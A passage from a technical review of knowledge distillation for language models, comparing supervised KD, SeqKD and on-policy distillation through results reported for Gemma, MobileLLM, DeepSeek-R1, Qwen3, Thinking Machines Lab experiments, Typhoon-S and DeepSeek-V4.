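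For a token with 50 possible successors and an error of 0.1, the student needs 5,000 appearances of the token without a teacher and one with a teacher. "I work at" has many possible continuations, so a teacher greatly reduces the amount of text the student needs. If a token has only one possible successor, a single appearance is enough with or without a teacher.

Goyal and colleagues included copying by adding trigger tokens. Within a sequence, a trigger is always followed by the same token, but that token changes between sequences, so the model has to look back to find it. Ordinary text gives the student the correct token, while an imperfect teacher puts some probability on wrong tokens, which adds noise. In experiments with small transformers, distilled students copied less accurately than students trained without distillation.

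These experiments probably exaggerate the harm, because they used a temperature of 2, which the paper's formula applies only to the teacher. With the 64-token vocabulary, that temperature would lower a teacher's probability for the correct token from 99% to 56% if the other tokens shared the rest equally. The large models used a temperature of 1, so this can't explain their problems with copying.

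Better evidence comes from training the large models differently. Leaving out the teacher's predictions on the 15% of tokens where the teacher was most certain restored part of what the student had lost on both copying tasks, with almost no change in its average on ordinary benchmarks. Leaving them out on 30% of tokens helped on only one of the tasks. The bigram proof also assumes that the student can copy any row exactly. It therefore explains how a teacher makes up for limited text, but not what a student loses by being small, which is the basis of Gu and colleagues' objection to forward KL.

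### Measures that would expose the gaps

Supervised KD gives the student no practice on its own prefixes, so the most relevant test is free generation. The student should write complete answers with the decoding settings users will have, and an answer key or a program should score them where possible. Researchers should count wrong answers separately from responses that contain no answer or reach the length limit, because the remedies differ.

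SeqKD's training data omits the alternatives to each response. Sampling several answers to the same prompt would show whether a student has lost those alternatives, provided that each student uses its own best temperature. MiniLLM measured diversity across answers to different prompts, so its result can't show this loss.

Calibration needs a separate test, even for newer methods. MiniLLM's students were better calibrated than its baselines, but *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation made models more accurate while leaving them severely overconfident. The teacher there had information during training that the student lacked when it was used. The teacher may also be overconfident. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), one teacher averaged 74.5% confidence on multiple-choice questions but got 44.7%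 right. A student that matched it perfectly would be just as badly calibrated, so calibration has to be measured against the correct answers, not the teacher's probabilities.

Testing a student on instructions unlike those in its training data, and checking its answers for factual accuracy, would show whether it has learned more than the form of its teacher's answers. Comparing it with a second student trained on human responses to the same training prompts would show which limits come from SeqKD and which come from fine-tuning in general.

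Agreement with the teacher is more useful as a diagnostic than as a goal. Overall agreement rises whenever both models become more accurate, so a better measure of imitation is how often the student repeats the teacher's wrong answers. The two divergences behind ExAccErr would also show whether the student still imitates the teacher on text the student has generated.

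## Reports from developers of released models

Companies that release language models can train students on far more text than most academic researchers can, and their technical reports describe which methods they chose. The quality of these models shows that distillation can be part of a successful training recipe, and Guigon and colleagues call it strong evidence that distillation works in pretraining. But the effect of distillation is hard to separate from other changes, because a new model usually also differs from the previous one in its data, architecture and later training, and developers seldom release a second version trained without a teacher. Their small side experiments can therefore be more informative about distillation than the finished models' scores.

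### Soft targets for trillions of tokens

Google DeepMind uses supervised KD to pretrain its open Gemma models. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters learned from a larger model's probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. They were trained with the soft-target cross-entropy loss that Hinton and colleagues used for classifiers, applied to every token of a fixed corpus. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion.

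Developers had been improving small models mainly by training them for longer, but the latest ones needed up to 15 trillion tokens for improvements of less than 1–2%. To get more out of each token, the Gemma team instead used distillation to simulate training on more text than was available.

As a test, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with and without a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Its average on three benchmarks was 67.7 with the teacher and 60.3 without. They also measured perplexity for smaller students of a 7-billion-parameter teacher:

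| Student | No teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

In the benchmark comparison, both models trained on the same amount of text, but distillation took more compute. Running this teacher on a token takes slightly more compute than training the student on it, so the student without a teacher could have trained on about twice as much text with the compute that distillation used.

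The perplexity gains are larger than those Guigon and colleagues found. Even allowing for rounding, distillation lowered the 1-billion-parameter student's log-perplexity by at least 0.06, compared with 0.03 for their 735-million-parameter student. The teachers may explain the difference. Guigon and colleagues' teacher had trained on less text than its student, while Google's had probably trained on much more than its student, so its probabilities could pass on information from text the student never saw.

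*Gemma 2* also compares the finished 2-billion-parameter model with its predecessor. The new model averaged 48.7 on 17 benchmarks and the old one 44.2, although the new one was trained on 2 trillion tokens rather than the predecessor's 3 trillion. The team presents this as confirmation that distillation helps, but they also changed the architecture, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the 500-billion-token experiment.

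According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google distilled all four sizes of the model, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 2 to 14 trillion tokens. At each position, the team kept the teacher's probabilities for only 256 of the vocabulary's 262,000 tokens, sampled in proportion to those probabilities. They set the other probabilities to zero and rescaled the 256 they kept to sum to 1.

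Unlike sample frequencies, these targets are biased toward likely tokens. In the earlier example, 200 unlikely tokens share 20% of the teacher's probability. If the 256 samples are independent, the rescaled target gives those tokens only about 5% on average. The student therefore learns from a more selective distribution than the teacher's, which, judging by Cha and Cho's experiments, may help a text generator more than it hurts.

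The team also compared a small and a large teacher for the same student. The small teacher was better for short training runs and the large one for long runs. They suspect that many studies favor small teachers because those studies stop training early. This fits Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law, in which a student gets better at imitating its teacher as it trains on more text.

Meta used a similar method for Llama 3.2 in 2024. It pruned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to make students with 1 and 3 billion parameters, then used the probabilities of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models as targets during pretraining. Because these students also inherited weights, their quality is weaker evidence about distillation than Google's side experiments are.

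Google also used soft targets to make compressed versions of Gemma 3 that store each weight with fewer bits. It fine-tuned them for about 5,000 steps to match the probabilities of the uncompressed model. Each student has the same architecture as its teacher and starts with nearly the same weights, so the objection that a small student can't represent the teacher's distribution hardly applies. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, which suggests that Google still uses distillation.

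### No benefit for MobileLLM

Meta had less success with models small enough to run on phones. In *MobileLLM* (2024), its researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to teach students with 125 and 350 million parameters. Training took 2.6 to 3.2 times as long as ordinary pretraining, and the students' accuracy was about the same or worse.

Saving the teacher's outputs could have reduced the extra time, but it wouldn't have made the students more accurate. The difference in size between teacher and student can't fully explain the result either. Google's 200-million-parameter student improved with a teacher 35 times its size, while Meta's larger student had a teacher only 20 times its size. But Google measured perplexity for 200-million-parameter students, and a small improvement in perplexity may not show up in benchmark accuracy.

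Meta's models were also strong without a teacher. The finished 350-million-parameter model, trained only on text, averaged 51.3% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 47.0% for the best earlier model of similar size. As in the hidden-layer experiments, a well-designed baseline may have left less for distillation to add.

### Large-scale SeqKD from DeepSeek-R1

SeqKD has succeeded most clearly with reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 responses prepared with its reasoning model R1 and an earlier model. The students received no reinforcement learning and did not use R1's probabilities.

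DeepSeek compared SeqKD from R1 with applying reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using rewards for correct answers. The model solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the same base model solved 72.6% after SeqKD. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train R1, which included extensive reinforcement learning, so it is a fair guide only for developers who can already use a strong teacher.

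Exposure bias does not always ruin students trained on fixed text, since these models did not fail even though their responses often run to thousands of tokens. One reason may be that DeepSeek used more than 60 times as many responses as the Dolly experiments. Reasoning models also often correct their own mistakes as they write, so a student trained on their responses may learn how to recover from an error even though another model made it.

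The size and quality of the student matter too. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives AIME 2024 scores of 55.5% and 69.7% for Qwen2.5 students with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on R1's data. The company itself fine-tuned the newer Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 responses from another reasoning model. That student scored 60% after training on half as many prompts as the 7-billion-parameter one.

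When Thinking Machines Lab trained a student with SeqKD, the student's score rose with the logarithm of the number of prompts after the first 50,000 to 100,000. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts in total. On that trend, each doubling of the number of prompts adds about four points.

### Adding on-policy distillation in Qwen3

Alibaba combined SeqKD with on-policy distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models. The largest models went through four stages of post-training, including two rounds of reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped most of this process. They first learned from responses that larger models had written both with and without explicit reasoning, then went through on-policy distillation from a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

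Alibaba also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| SeqKD, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| SeqKD, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation was better on both tests and took a tenth of the GPU time. The difference on GPQA-Diamond is two points, and AIME has 30 problems, although Alibaba reduced the noise by averaging 64 attempts at each problem. The GPU time also excludes training the teacher, but Alibaba would have trained the large models anyway and could use them to teach six students.

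Distillation also improved the share of problems the student could solve in 64 attempts. But Cui and colleagues gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts and found that their on-policy students solved no problem that it could not. A method can therefore improve the 64-attempt score by making rare solutions much more common, without producing new ones.

In these results, on-policy distillation began from a student that SeqKD had already taught to reason, so they don't show that it can replace SeqKD. That first stage may also prevent some of the failures in earlier experiments. For example, Zhang and colleagues' student never learned from its own text the marker its teacher uses to end a response. The Gemma 3 report notes that pretrained and instruction-tuned Gemma models use different markers. Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses teaches the marker directly.

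Google had already combined the methods in Gemma 2, which it fine-tuned mostly on responses from a larger model and also distilled on the student's own text. It post-trained Gemma 3 with an improved version of distillation and reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 75.6 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 55.6 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Part of that gain probably comes from reinforcement learning, because Google used it to reward correct solutions to math problems.

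### What on-policy distillation costs

Alibaba's comparison doesn't show what the student would have gained from more SeqKD. Thinking Machines Lab addressed that question with the student that had reached 60%. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 training steps, and the company compared the additional compute with its estimate for SeqKD:

| Method | AIME 2024 | Student's operations | Teacher's operations |
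|---|---|---|---|
| More SeqKD | about 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

If the teacher's responses already exist, on-policy distillation uses about one-ninth as much compute as SeqKD, counting only the student's share of SeqKD's compute. If the developer must also generate the responses, it uses about one-thirtieth as much.

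The comparison changes the teacher as well as the method. The SeqKD responses came from QwQ-32B. For on-policy distillation, the company calculated compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Alibaba had made Qwen3-8B from the same base model as the student, so the student was learning from a version of itself with better post-training. A developer whose teacher comes from another family may save much less compute.

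The company rewarded each sampled token using only that token's log (p / q). It also tried counting later tokens, which it considered more mathematically correct, but performance did not improve. So the long-range gradient in MiniLLM may matter less for a student that has already learned to imitate reasoning. Because this reward does not depend on finishing a response, the trainer can also save time by stopping responses early.

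Thinking Machines Lab illustrated the scoring with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave its worst scores to tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from what the student had already written.

The company calls this reward "unhackable" because a low reverse KL means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. But in Cui and colleagues' failed run, the teacher gave high scores to repetitive text. The claim is more likely to hold for a student whose text already closely resembles the teacher's.

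In another experiment, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Shorter responses and smaller batches also helped reduce total compute by a factor of 50 to 100. The company explains that reinforcement learning gives feedback once per response, while a teacher gives it on every token. The reduced total covers only the compute the student needed to copy a known solution, and excludes the compute reinforcement learning used to find it.

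### Repairing and teaching instruction following

Thinking Machines Lab also tested instruction following with IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with chat responses that Qwen3-8B had written.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
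| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled on-policy | 41% | 83% |

The teacher in the last step was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts were unrelated to the documents. Distillation restored most of the model's ability to follow instructions without erasing what it had learned. Fine-tuning alone did not achieve this with any mixture of documents and chat. Training on chat responses from Qwen3-8B itself also preserved the model's abilities better than training on responses from the larger, stronger Qwen3-32B.

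In a related experiment, SeqKD failed even though the teacher and student were the same model. The company sampled responses from Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 1 and fine-tuned that model on them. There was no capacity gap and nothing to learn, yet fine-tuning at every practical learning rate made the model worse at following instructions.

Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that each batch is a finite sample, which differs slightly from the model's true distribution. Training on it moves the model away from its starting point, so the training text no longer comes from the model's current distribution. With supervised KD on the same responses, the gradient would initially be exactly zero, because the two models' distributions match at every position. The damage therefore begins with training on single sampled tokens instead of the teacher's probabilities, before exposure bias can have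 any effect.

In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) used distillation to turn a base model into an assistant for Thai and English on only four to eight GPUs. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 student on 340,000 examples, including 40,000 Thai prompts with responses from a much larger Qwen3 model. They then distilled it on 160,000 of those examples using GKD with forward KL and the teacher's full probabilities. The paper gives the student's size as 4 billion parameters in one place and 8 billion in another.

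| Test | SFT | SFT, then distillation | Alibaba's own Qwen3 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, English | 70.9 | 83.2 | 87.4 |
| IFEval, Thai | 73.4 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| Thai with natural use of English | 65.4 | 93.4 | 96.2 |
| MATH500, English | 50.4 | 74.0 | 87.2 |
| MATH500, Thai | 70.9 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| Thai exams and knowledge | 61.3 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
| Average of 14 tests | 37.5 | 43.9 | 48.1 |

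Distillation helped most with following instructions and with writing Thai that mixes in English as Thai speakers do. It barely changed the student's knowledge, which Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai think comes mostly from pretraining.

They attribute the gains to both the teacher's probabilities and the student-written text, but only 25% of the training steps used text from the student. The rest used ordinary supervised KD on fixed responses. Without a student trained entirely with supervised KD, it is unclear how much the student-written text added. The model trained with SFT alone also received less training in total. The experiment is therefore at least as encouraging for supervised KD as for on-policy distillation.

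Training on the teacher's probabilities in other languages also seems to have improved the student's performance in Thai. When the researchers removed the Thai examples from both stages, SFT alone scored 57.4 on Thai IFEval, and distillation raised that to 72.6. On the test of Thai mixed with English, the score rose from 34.4 to 80.8.

Using only the teacher's most likely tokens lowered the overall average from 43.9 to 42.8. The whole drop came from one test, Thai mixed with English, where the score fell from 93.4 to 69.8. The average of the other 13 tests rose slightly. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai suggest that rare tokens matter more in a language with less training data, where a single bad character can spoil a sentence.

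They also applied the recipe to an 8-billion-parameter base model with extra pretraining on Thai. On tests originally written in Thai, plus one that requires looking up information, the student averaged 71.2, compared with 66.7 for Qwen3-8B. Across the full set of Thai and English tests, it scored 50.0, below Qwen3-8B's 54.0.

### Merging specialists in DeepSeek-V4

Developers now also use on-policy distillation to combine models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as math and programming, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then used them to teach one general model. This replaced a stage in which earlier versions learned several kinds of tasks together through reinforcement learning.

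The student writes responses, and training minimizes a weighted sum of its reverse KL from each teacher:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(q || pᵢ)

Each specialist's weight reflects its importance, and the aim is for the student to learn mainly from the specialist that suits the task. DeepSeek computes the KL over the whole vocabulary because it found that scoring only the sampled token makes the gradients noisy and often destabilizes training. Thinking Machines Lab got good results scoring only sampled tokens, but in much smaller experiments with one teacher.

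DeepSeek saves each teacher's final hidden states, which are much smaller than the full list of logits, and recomputes the logits from them during training. Saving every logit from every teacher would take too much space because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens.

Long responses also caused a problem because a computer failure or a more urgent job was more likely to interrupt them. Restarting interrupted responses from the beginning would have favored short answers. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the student generates it so that generation can resume where it stopped, a step that is unnecessary when training on a fixed dataset.

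DeepSeek reports that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes from averaging specialists' weights or training on mixed tasks, but its description of the method includes no controlled comparison. Song and Zheng caution that good specialists don't automatically produce a student with all their strengths. DeepSeek's setup seems favorable by Li and colleagues' criteria, because the specialists appear to share a pretrained model with the student and each has learned something new through reinforcement learning.

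Fu and colleagues cite public reports on MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, along with those from Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab, as signs of a broader move toward on-policy distillation.

### When the older methods are enough

Google's and DeepSeek's results show that the older methods can work on text generators. Supervised KD improved Google's decoder-only models when the amount of text was held equal, and SeqKD on R1's responses produced strong reasoning models. In MobileLLM, supervised KD did not improve the students, but they were very small.

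The stage of training explains much of the choice to use a fixed corpus. A newly initialized student generates nonsense, so a teacher's feedback on its text would be nearly useless, and generating trillions of tokens one at a time would be far too slow. A fixed corpus avoids both problems. During pretraining, the student is also learning to predict text in general, and later training can correct many flaws in the text it generates.

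In post-training, a large set of good responses can improve a strong student substantially, as it did for R1's distilled models. On-policy distillation becomes attractive once more responses bring little improvement and the student's own text is good enough for the teacher to evaluate. It also suits a model that has lost an ability, because an earlier version of the model, which is already similar to the student, can serve as the teacher.

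Developers' choices depend on their access to the teacher. Alibaba and DeepSeek own both teacher and student, so they can use the teacher's full probabilities and give both models the same tokenizer. Gemma 3 shares a tokenizer with Google's larger Gemini 2.0 models. Developers without such access mostly have to rely on SeqKD.

Developers who have the teacher's probabilities could also use supervised KD on the teacher's responses between SeqKD and on-policy distillation. This would give the student the full distribution at each position without the need to generate new text. Neither Alibaba's comparison nor Thinking Machines Lab's includes a student trained this way, so part of the advantage they report for on-policy distillation may come from the teacher's probabilities rather than the student's own text.
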